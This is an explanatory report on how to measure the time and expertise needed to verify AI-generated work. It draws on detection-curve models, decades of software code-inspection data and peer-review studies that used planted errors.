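# Measuring how long and how much expertise it takes to verify AI outputs

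## What it means to measure the cost of checking

Verification means deciding whether a finished output is correct or acceptable. AI systems now write code, reports and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them, so anyone who relies on that work has to decide how much of it to check, who should check it and when to stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

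Scalable oversight is the research field that most needs to know how much time and expertise checking takes. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI. Oversight can fail because the outputs are too hard to check or because there are too many of them, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm people first. Researchers have proposed remedies such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Testing a remedy requires measuring how often and how fast the reviewer reaches the right verdict with and without it. Some of the field already works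 with probabilities of this kind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to research on how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in capability between the overseer and the system.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take ninety minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

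Whether the brief can be verified depends on the reviewer, the time available and the certainty required. The first analyst can verify it in about half an hour. Someone who has never opened a company filing might need an afternoon, and might still miss an operating margin computed from the wrong line. An analyst who can accept a one-in-ten chance of missing an error can stop much sooner than one who can't.

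### The detection curve

Write $s(t, e)$ for the probability that a reviewer of expertise $e$ has found an error that is there after looking for a time $t$. This is the detection curve. Its simplest form, for one reviewer, is

$$s(t) = 1 - e^{-t/k},$$

where $k$ is the mean time to find an error that is there. The formula follows from a single assumption: as long as the error stays hidden, the next minute is as likely to turn it up as any earlier minute was. Lijo takes it from B. O. Koopman's 1946 US Navy report on search. With $k$ = 10 minutes, the reviewer has an even chance of having found the error after 7 minutes, a 90% chance after 23 and a 99% chance after 46.

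The verification time is the time $t_p$ at which the curve reaches a chosen probability $p$, so $t_p = k \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$. For the reviewer above, this is 23 minutes at 90% reliability. A verification time means little without a stated reliability, because the same reviewer could truthfully report 7 minutes (at 50%) or 46 minutes (at 99%) for the same brief.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same curve but multiplies effort by the worker's skill, so someone twice as skilled needs half the time. Under this assumption, expertise only makes checking faster, and a novice given enough time with the filings would find everything.

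That is wrong for a lot of work. A claim that an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, observe, or may lie beyond the competence of a researcher from another field. A large $k$ can describe the novice's days. No finite $k$ describes the researcher from another field, who needs a curve with a ceiling:

$$s(t, e) = c(e)\left(1 - e^{-t/k(e)}\right).$$

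Here $c(e)$ is the share of errors that a reviewer of this expertise can find at all, and $k(e)$ is the mean time to find one of those. With $c$ = 0.8 and $k$ = 10 minutes, the reviewer finds 50% of the errors in about 10 minutes and 75% in about 28. The verification time at 90% is infinite because this reviewer can find only 80% of the errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers one possible explanation for such a ceiling. In its model, the material a reviewer must keep in mind limits the chance of carrying out a check, however much effort the reviewer makes, and expertise loosens that limit. The model is illustrative and is not based on data.

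Psychologists have fitted curves like this for decades, to much faster decisions. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes an experiment in which people identified a letter surrounded by distracting letters, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder displays, people with low and high working memory did equally badly at the shortest times and seemed to level off at the same accuracy, but their accuracy rose at different rates in between. A test at a single middling deadline would have shown one group making more errors, but not whether that group was slower or less able. Any study that gives every reviewer one hour and reports one percentage has the same ambiguity. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* traces the case for measuring whole curves to the psychologist Wickelgren. Studies of review can also measure them by varying the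 time allowed, even though reviewing a brief is very different from identifying a letter.

Lijo did so with an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs, each with one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' statements, and the number of lookups it was allowed stood in for time. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors, on 25 drafts per budget. The exponential curve fits a little better than a straight line, with $k$ at 3.1 lookups. The fit is still rough, since the curve predicts about 62% at three lookups and can never reach 100%. The reviewer reached 100% because nine lookups cover every line of the brief, but few outputs come with such a short and complete list of things to check.

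Ceilings are hard to measure. Medical statisticians have an equivalent model, the mixture cure model, in which a share of patients never relapses. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which everyone eventually has the event, and cut off observation after two to three units of time. The standard tests indicated that there was a plateau and that the follow-up was long enough. The fitted model estimated that about 55% would never have the event, when the true share was zero. Extending observation to between six and seven units lowered the estimate to 25%.

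A mix of easy and hard errors is enough to produce the same illusion in review. Suppose half the errors take an average of 2 minutes to find and the other half take an average of an hour. The reviewer has found 50% of the errors after five minutes and only 57% after ten, which looks like a ceiling on a graph. But after an hour, the reviewer has found 82%.

### Accepting a correct output

The detection curve describes outputs that are wrong. But a reviewer doesn't know which outputs those are, and usually has to decide what to believe after finding no errors.

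Say that 20 of every 100 briefs contain an error. A reviewer with $s$ = 0.5 catches 10 of them. The other 90 briefs pass, and 10 of those are wrong, so a brief that has passed still has an 11% chance of containing an error. With $s$ = 0.9 the reviewer catches 18, and 2 of the remaining 82 are wrong, or 2.4%. In general, if a share $q$ of outputs is wrong, the chance of an error after a clean review is

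$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

If a reviewer can find only a limited share of errors, this number can't fall below a certain level, however long the review lasts. If the limit is 80%, for example, the remaining chance is at least 4.8%.

Accepting also takes longer than catching. The review of a wrong brief can end the moment the error turns up. A correct brief offers no such moment, and the reviewer has to go on finding nothing until that has become convincing. With $k$ = 10 minutes and 20% of briefs wrong, getting the remaining chance down to 1% takes 32 minutes of fruitless looking, about three times the average time to find a real error. If only 5% of briefs are wrong to begin with, it takes about 17 minutes. (Whether those minutes are worth spending depends on what an escaped error costs.)

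Longer outputs are even harder to accept. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who has time to check only some of the claims in a document. Suppose half of all documents contain exactly two false claims and the other half none. For a document that passes review to have at least an 80% chance of being sound, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For a 90% chance, the numbers are 7 and 53. The calculation assumes that every claim takes the same effort to check, which isn't true of real claims. Page count is a poor substitute for timing reviewers because, as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

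All of this assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct output. A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while limiting the share of valid ones wrongly rejected. The paper deals with scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. In the example of the briefs, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors but also rejects a quarter of the correct briefs sends back 38 of every 100, including 20 that are correct.

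### From one output to many

Checking times can range from seconds for a misquoted date to months for a difficult proof, so a few very long checks can dominate the average. A common model for such times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It is a natural first guess when the causes of delay multiply, for example when a document is twice as long and each page takes three times as long to follow. Real times may include more extreme cases than it predicts.

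The median of a lognormal is $e^{\mu}$, and the mean is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, which is always larger. The 90th percentile, the time within which a reviewer finishes nine outputs in ten, is $e^{\mu + 1.28\sigma}$. The median describes a typical output. The mean, multiplied by the number of outputs, gives the hours of review an organisation has to pay for. High percentiles identify the outputs that reviewers won't finish in the time they have. Percentiles are also useful when some verification times are infinite, because even a few such cases make the mean infinite, while the median stays finite as long as they are fewer than half.

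Data from METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, suggest how much completion times vary between people. METR used the geometric mean to combine the times of people who completed the same task. The ordinary mean would have been about 25% higher. If the times are lognormally distributed, the geometric mean equals the median, and a gap of that size implies that one person in ten takes well over twice the median time. These times are for doing tasks rather than checking them, and they exclude everyone who gave up.

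A few extreme cases can reverse a comparison. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) compares review lags for AI-associated security fixes on GitHub with the historical record. The mean lag is 35.2 days in the historical record and about 22 days for AI-associated fixes, so the AI-associated fixes seem to be reviewed faster. But the longest historical lag is 2,319 days, and the longest AI-associated lag is 91.9. When every lag is capped at 91.9 days, the historical mean drops to 8.3 days, and the AI-associated fixes take about two weeks longer on average.

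Those are calendar days, so the 2,319 days do not measure how long anyone spent reading a patch. Review effort is the working time a reviewer spends on an output. Review latency is the calendar time from submission to verdict, including the time the output spends waiting. An organisation short of reviewers needs to know review effort, while a developer waiting for an answer cares about latency. Records of when work was submitted and approved give only latency.

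*Queue & AI* (2026) applies queueing theory to workplaces where AI drafts are easy to produce and expert attention is scarce. It calls for measuring the full distribution of the time people spend, including corrections and later rework, instead of the average alone. The distribution matters because, in the classical formula for a single reviewer with randomly arriving work, waiting time grows with the variability of review times as well as their mean. If reviews take exactly an hour each and keep the reviewer busy 80% of the time, an output waits two hours on average. If reviews still average an hour but follow a lognormal distribution with $\sigma$ = 1, the average wait is 5.4 hours.

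Some latency comes from waiting for outcomes rather than from queues. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* stresses how long it can take to learn whether a judgement was right, which takes years in corporate strategy or venture capital. An expert may spend an hour reviewing a corporate strategy, but nobody can score the expert's verdict until long afterwards.

### Recording expertise

Expertise, the $e$ in $s(t, e)$, is the hardest part to measure. Researchers usually record credentials or years of experience because both are easy to collect, but the evidence that either predicts accuracy is weak. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 life-science professionals in six workshops rated one another's expertise and then answered factual questions from their own field. The ratings tracked years of experience fairly closely but accuracy poorly. None of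 the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, although with 13 to 25 people per workshop, a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected.

The pattern is much the same when people judge others' work. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a medical journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. A model using all the background variables scored 0.52 to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, so there was less variation in quality to predict. The editors' ratings also aren't counts of the errors reviewers found.

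Credentials sometimes matter. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people with a relevant formal qualification diagnosed more accurately, as did people who were more confident in their diagnoses, while years of work made no significant difference. A credential may help when it certifies the skill being tested. A professorship may not certify skill at finding errors in manuscripts.

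Familiarity with the particular material probably matters more than seniority, since a senior researcher can be an expert on one page of a document and a novice on the next. But familiarity is hard to record, because people overestimate how well they understand work they have merely seen a lot of. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding directly, by having auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without AI help.

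The remaining option is measured accuracy, which means giving reviewers outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch. It comes closest to the quantity in the curve, but the score depends on the time allowed and on which errors the experimenter planted. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from the wrong company, an error that left a visible duplicate in the draft, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Somebody also has to know the right answers beforehand, which is hardest to arrange for the outputs that people struggle to judge.

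## Code inspection before AI, 1976 to 2018

Software engineers began timing their reviews in the 1970s because late corrections were so expensive. At IBM, fixing an error in the last half of a project cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early, according to Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Fagan's remedy was the formal inspection, a scheduled meeting at which a small team reads a design or a piece of code to find errors. Teams recorded how many lines they covered, how long it took and what they found, and those records are some of the earliest data on software reviews.

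### Fagan's inspections

A Fagan inspection takes about four people: the program's designer, the coder who implements the design, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each of them first studies the material alone. The team finds most errors later, in a meeting where one person (usually the coder) paraphrases the material aloud and covers every branch of the logic at least once. When a question from the others exposes an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the team moves on. They don't look for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. The author fixes the errors afterwards and the moderator checks the fixes. If the fixes affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

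For operating-system code, Fagan gives planning rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At these rates, a thousand lines takes each person about 8 hours of preparation and 6.7 hours of meeting, or 59 hours for a team of four, not counting time to correct errors. Fagan also observed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing other work for a while. Fagan allows two two-hour sessions a day, enough for 600 lines at the meeting rate.

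Inspections of business software went faster. At the insurer Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code of a 4,439-statement program. The code meetings covered 539 statements an hour. Together the two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another 8 per thousand. Fagan recommends tracking errors found per hour but doesn't report any such rates. The Aetna figures imply about 11 errors per meeting hour, or about 1.6 per person-hour if four people attended and their preparation time is included.

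Fagan reports that the inspections found 38 of the 46 errors, or 82%. The true share could be lower, since the 46 include only errors that somebody had noticed by the end of six months' use. In operating-system work, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, although those teams inspected code at less than a third of Aetna's speed. So lines per hour are a poor guide to thoroughness unless the code is similar. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review that puts the average share of errors found at 57% for code and design documents.

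### Reading speed and fatigue

The best-known figures on how fast reviewers read code come from SmartBear, a company that sold code review software. It collected data on 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems over ten months ending in May 2006. Fifty developers used SmartBear's tool to review every change to a conferencing product before adding it to the code base, and the tool logged lines of code, person-hours and defects. SmartBear analysed the data itself, summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, and described the statistical methods in a book.

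Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and also fewer when they read faster. SmartBear set a maximum of 400 lines per review and advises against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suspects that anyone going above 1,000 lines an hour isn't really reading the code. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post, highlights the finding that defect density was below average in 87% of cases where reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour. Cisco's developers were often well over these limits. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 per review, though a few enormous reviews could account for much of the total.

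Slower reviews may have found more defects partly because reviewers needed time to describe each defect. People may also skim code that they have good reason to trust. SmartBear counted the defects reviewers found but didn't know how many the code contained, so the study can't show what share of defects reviewers caught at any speed.

SmartBear also counted as a defect anything reviewers thought had to change before they could accept the code. Fagan counted only conditions that would cause a malfunction or keep the program from doing what it should. This difference is one reason not to compare SmartBear's typical rate of 15 defects an hour with the 1.6 per person-hour at Aetna.

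Low defect counts are especially hard to interpret. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, programmers had annotated their code for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. The programmers may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only the code they mentioned. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code. That is decent evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't show what they missed.

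*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used better data for this purpose. It analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers review their own work and log their time and every defect they find, including those found later in testing. Researchers can therefore calculate what share of the known defects a review caught. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers caught nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability, so better programmers reading more slowly doesn't fully explain the result. However, the study did not assign review speeds at random, and programmers checking their own code may still have the misunderstanding that caused the error. *Quality Is Free,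 Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which used later data from the same kind of course, found that design reviews caught 53% of design errors.

The detection curve suggests what these numbers imply at other speeds. Suppose a programmer reading 200 lines an hour finds exactly half the errors. If the curve has no ceiling, the same programmer would find 29% at 400 lines an hour and 75% at 100. If the programmer could never find more than 60% of the errors, however slow the review, the figures would be 36% and 58%. The two cases are much easier to tell apart at low speed, so very slow reviews are the most informative about ceilings, but they are also the most expensive to run.

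The simple exponential curve is based on the assumption that reviewers don't tire. Fagan put the decline in their productivity at two hours. SmartBear put it at 60 to 90 minutes, citing other research as well as its own, and recommended stopping after one hour, but that recommendation comes largely from dividing its limit of 400 lines by its limit of 400 lines an hour. If reviewers do tire, the curve for a long session flattens even though they could find more errors after a break, and an experimenter who never gives them a break could easily mistake tiredness for a lack of expertise.

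### Skill and years of experience

Some reviewers find many more errors than others under the same conditions. In *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000) used a behavioural theory of group performance to explain why. They argued that individuals' expertise at the task matters most to how well a review goes, ahead of how the group organises itself. The paper sets out a theory and a programme of research, so its central claim still needed testing.

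An experiment on industrial inspections supports it. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 developers to each inspection, and also varied whether one team or two inspected the code. None of this significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects, although some arrangements took much longer in calendar time. In a statistical model of the results, the structure of the inspection explained about 2% of the variation in defects found, and the inputs explained about half. The inputs included the size and function of the code and whether either of two particular reviewers took part. All 11 developers were experienced, so a rule requiring experience would not have singled out those two.

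A security experiment published in 2013 tested whether experience makes developers better at code review. Researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. With 30 developers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but probably not a large one.

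The security experiment is consistent with Sauer and colleagues' claim, which concerns skill at the task, because it shows that experience is a weak indicator of that skill. A developer can write web pages for ten years without once looking for an injection attack. Research on programmers following disciplined processes similarly found that the quality of their software depended on their ability but not on their years of experience. To contradict the claim, a study would have to find that reviewers who did well on one set of known errors did no better than anyone else on a similar set.

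In the security experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some apparent differences in skill may therefore come from how readily they report suspected vulnerabilities.

Reviewers can also miss flaws that they know how to find. In a later experiment on code that failed to check its input properly, many developers who missed the flaw found it once the researchers warned them that it was there. Sixty participants still couldn't find it after the warning. A checklist or a hint might considerably shorten verification time for the first group, but the second group would probably need training or have to be replaced by other reviewers.

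### Estimating the errors nobody found

Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Fagan suggested estimating it from past performance. If a team's inspections usually find half the errors, and today's inspection found ten, about ten remain. But this assumes today's inspection was as good as usual, and a low count could equally result from good code or a bad inspection.

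A second reviewer offers a way out. Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. This is called capture-recapture, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its introduction to software inspection to 1992. Two reviewers read the same code separately. If the first finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

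$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first reviewer finds 10 errors and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The second reviewer has then found 40% of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, then 8 is 40% of the total, which is 20. Together the reviewers have found 14 different errors, so about 6 remain.

The same numbers also give each reviewer's detection rate, which is 40% for the second and, by the same reasoning, 50% for the first. If both reviewers also record their time, each rate is a rough point on that reviewer's detection curve. The method doesn't require planted errors or answers known in advance, so it is attractive for work that nobody can mark.

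Small numbers make the estimate unreliable. One fewer shared error in the example would raise the total from 20 to almost 27, and with no shared errors the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman, $\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$, avoids dividing by zero and gives 18.8 errors in the original example. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of reviewer ability and error difficulty, and compared how often six estimators led to the right decision about whether to inspect again. Chapman's performed best, and it also beat the usual industry practice of never inspecting a second time.

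The formula assumes that one reviewer's finding an error makes the other no more or less likely to find it. Having the reviewers work separately doesn't guarantee this. If some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Suppose a program has 20 easy errors that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors, and 13 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 25. The reviewers have found 23 between them, so they would think they had missed about 2, when they had missed 17.

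The estimate falls even further short when neither reviewer can see a certain kind of error, because a hundred more errors of that kind would leave $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ unchanged. Two reviewers who have the same training, or who have misread the specification in the same way, can agree closely and be wrongly reassured. But if one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will predict many errors that don't exist.

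In practice the estimates do tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say this is because software reviews don't fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience, although El-Emam and Laitenberger note that their test documents did not come from software engineering. The correction also brings back some of the reliance on past performance that the method was meant to remove. Having more reviewers allows models in which some errors are harder to find than others, and *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* found on real inspection data that the number of inspectors strongly affected accuracy. But adding reviewers does not make it possible to estimate how many errors none of them could find. A capture-recapture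 figure is most safely read as a rough minimum, provided the reviewers were looking for the same things.

### Review at Google

By the 2010s most organisations had dropped the inspection meeting. Reviewers read small changes when it suited them, and the review software kept logs. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) used such logs to study about 9 million changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 engineers about a change each had recently submitted.

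The median change at Google altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median review took under 4 hours from start to finish, compared with 17.5 hours to approval at the chipmaker AMD and 14.7 to 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects. These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. Sadowski and colleagues attribute Google's speed to a culture of quick replies, with small changes and single reviewers probably helping.

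The study measured review effort separately by grouping a reviewer's actions on a change, such as opening it or writing a comment, into sessions with no more than 10 minutes between one action and the next. Over five weeks in late 2016, the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The method would not have counted 15 minutes that a reviewer spent reading a difficult function without taking any action, so it probably underestimates how long the hardest reviews take.

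The median developer at Google reviewed 4 changes a week, which suggests roughly 40 minutes per change. Very long changes take up a large share of the reviewing time but barely affect the median length of 24 lines, so dividing 24 lines by 40 minutes, which gives 36 lines an hour, does not measure how fast Google's engineers read. Comparing their reading speed with Fagan's 150 lines an hour would require the time and length of each review.

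None of these figures measures how many errors reviewers caught. Only 2 of the 44 engineers in the survey said that the comments on their change had found a bug. This may not have mattered much to Google, since the employee who helped introduce code review there said its main purpose was to make code understandable and treated finding bugs as a bonus. Changes also receive fewer comments the longer their author has worked at the company. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers familiar with the code base have fewer questions, but experienced authors may also make fewer mistakes, or their colleagues may trust them more.

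Most changes in the logs received no comment beyond the approval. The logs don't show how many of those changes still contained an error. Google could have estimated how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in a sample of changes. It could also have traced bugs found later back to the reviews where they were missed, though this would have left out bugs that nobody found.

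## Peer review: hours spent and errors missed

Before publishing a paper, most scientific journals send it to two or more researchers in the same field, who report its problems and recommend whether to accept it. This process, called peer review, has produced decades of data on experts checking other experts' work. The data on hours come mostly from asking reviewers how long they spent, and those on missed errors mostly from giving reviewers manuscripts with planted errors.

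### Hours per review

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers spent about 131 million hours on journal articles in 2020. That is a year of full-time work for 74,000 people, using an American working year of 1,767 hours. The estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, 21.8 million reviews and six hours per review. Nobody counts reviews worldwide, so Aczel and colleagues assumed three for each of the 4.7 million articles published that year and two for each of an estimated 3.8 million that journals rejected after review. Publons, a service where researchers record their reviews, had earlier estimated only 68.5 million hours a year, according to its owner, Clarivate. Publons assumed five hours per review and counted articles in a smaller database.

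Surveys disagree on how long a peer review takes. The median was 2.4 hours in an early survey of 234 reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health*, cited in *How to peer review a manuscript* (Moher, 2025). *Scientific sinkhole* reports a median of 4 hours, with another 2 hours for re-reviewing a revised paper, and a 2016 survey found a median of 5 hours. The means are higher, at 6 hours in a 2009 survey of 3,597 reviewers, 7.35 hours among Austrian social scientists in *The political economy of academic publishing*, and 8.5 hours in a 2008 survey.

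A minority of very slow reviewers accounts for part of the gap between medians and means. In SciPinion's *The current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of respondents took 2 to 4 hours, 31% took 4 to 8, 15% took 8 to 16, and 7% took more than 16. If the first three groups average the middle of their ranges, the slowest group averages 20 hours, and the remaining 6% take an hour, the mean is 6.4 hours, although the median is only a little over 4. On those assumptions, the slowest 22% would put in half the hours if everyone did the same number of reviews. However, a study of Publons records presented at the Peer Review Congress found that 20% of reviewers did 59% of the reviews, so the worldwide total depends heavily on how fast those people work.

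Some reviewers may take longer because they get harder papers. A trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, avoided this problem by sending all reviewers the same papers and asking them to record their time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers took 117 minutes on average and the others took 109, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes. If the times are lognormally distributed, the median is about 100 minutes, and one reviewer in ten needs more than 200 for the same paper.

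Two hours is well below most of the survey figures. The trial's papers were straightforward, and the reviewers, who knew they were in a study, may have made less effort. But Aczel and colleagues point out that people also tend to overestimate how long they work, and they found no objective measurements of reviewing time.

Reviewers say they spend less time on very poor or very good papers, according to anecdotal evidence reported by Clarivate. This makes sense for very poor papers but is more worrying for very good ones, because accepting sound work should take longer than catching an error, and some reviewers may be relying on a good first impression.

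### Weeks of waiting

Journals wait much longer for a review than the reviewer spends working on it. After agreeing to review a paper, reviewers took a median of 16.4 days and a mean of 19.1 to return their report, according to Publons data summarised by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2018). Five hours of reviewing is about 1% of 19.1 days. Knowledgespeak reports worldwide totals from the same data of 2.9 million days spent reviewing and 260 million days spent waiting for reviews. Using turnaround time to measure effort would therefore overestimate it by a factor of about 90.

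Authors wait longer still. *Inefficient scientific peer review process takes 4 months on average* (2017) reports authors' experiences that Smits and Huisman of Radboud University collected on a website. Editors first have to find willing reviewers, which has become harder. EASE notes that researchers accepted about 54% of review invitations in 2013 and 44% in 2017.

### Planted errors

In the 1990s, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five, according to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). They published the full study in 1998. Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles* (2023) quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*,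 as saying that 20% of reviewers spotted nothing in what appears to be the same experiment.

Godlee and colleagues also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and it did no better or worse than the groups that knew. This is evidence that planted-error tests capture how people normally review.

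Error counts can still understate how well a reviewer did. One of the reviewers wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller list. This reviewer scores poorly out of eight, although the verdict was right. Because the reviewer stopped after finding enough to reject the paper, the time they would have needed to find the other errors is a censored observation.

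The larger *BMJ* trial randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers were sent three papers describing randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

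Some of these reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But that can't explain most of the misses, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

Reviewers also differed a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and finding one had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. The extra variation could come from differences in skill or effort, or from some reviewers stopping early.

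In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report that training helped reviewers find more errors for a while. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the face-to-face group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About half of that gap arose because the untrained group did worse on this paper than on the first. The trained reviewers found more errors without taking longer. Training also affected verdicts, as 24% of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper, compared with 8% of the self-taught group. By the third paper, the differences in errors found were smaller and no longer significant after adjustment for reviewers' baseline performance.

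Reviewers' expectations also affect how many errors they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment had made no difference. A detection curve measured on papers with null results might therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in papers with positive results.

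### More hours or different expertise

Black and colleagues (1998), in *What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?*, found that review quality rose with time spent, but only up to about three hours. If reviewers find less than a third of major errors in two hours, giving them longer may therefore be of limited help.

Suppose a reviewer has found 30% of a paper's errors after two hours. If the reviewer could eventually find every error, another two hours would catch 30% of the rest, bringing the total to 51%. Two hours from a second, equally good reviewer working independently would have the same effect. But if the first reviewer can find only 35% of the errors at all, two more hours bring the total to just 34%. A second reviewer with the same blind spots adds no more than that, while one with unrelated blind spots still brings the total to 51%. Once a reviewer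 has found nearly all the errors they can, finding more requires someone with different expertise.

Black and colleagues' result suggests such a ceiling, but they measured quality by ratings rather than by errors found, and the reviewers chose how long to spend. A reviewer who takes five hours may have a harder paper or know less about the subject, and might have done a worse job in three. Average ratings could then be flat across reviewing times even if every reviewer would benefit from more time. Researchers would have to assign reviewing times at random to find out.

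There is better evidence that the kind of expertise matters. Early results from a related trial, also in the 1997 abstracts, covered 286 pairs of reviews. Reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than other reviewers. Academic position, a doctorate and the number of papers refereed per year had no detectable effect. Callaham and Tercier later found much the same at another medical journal.

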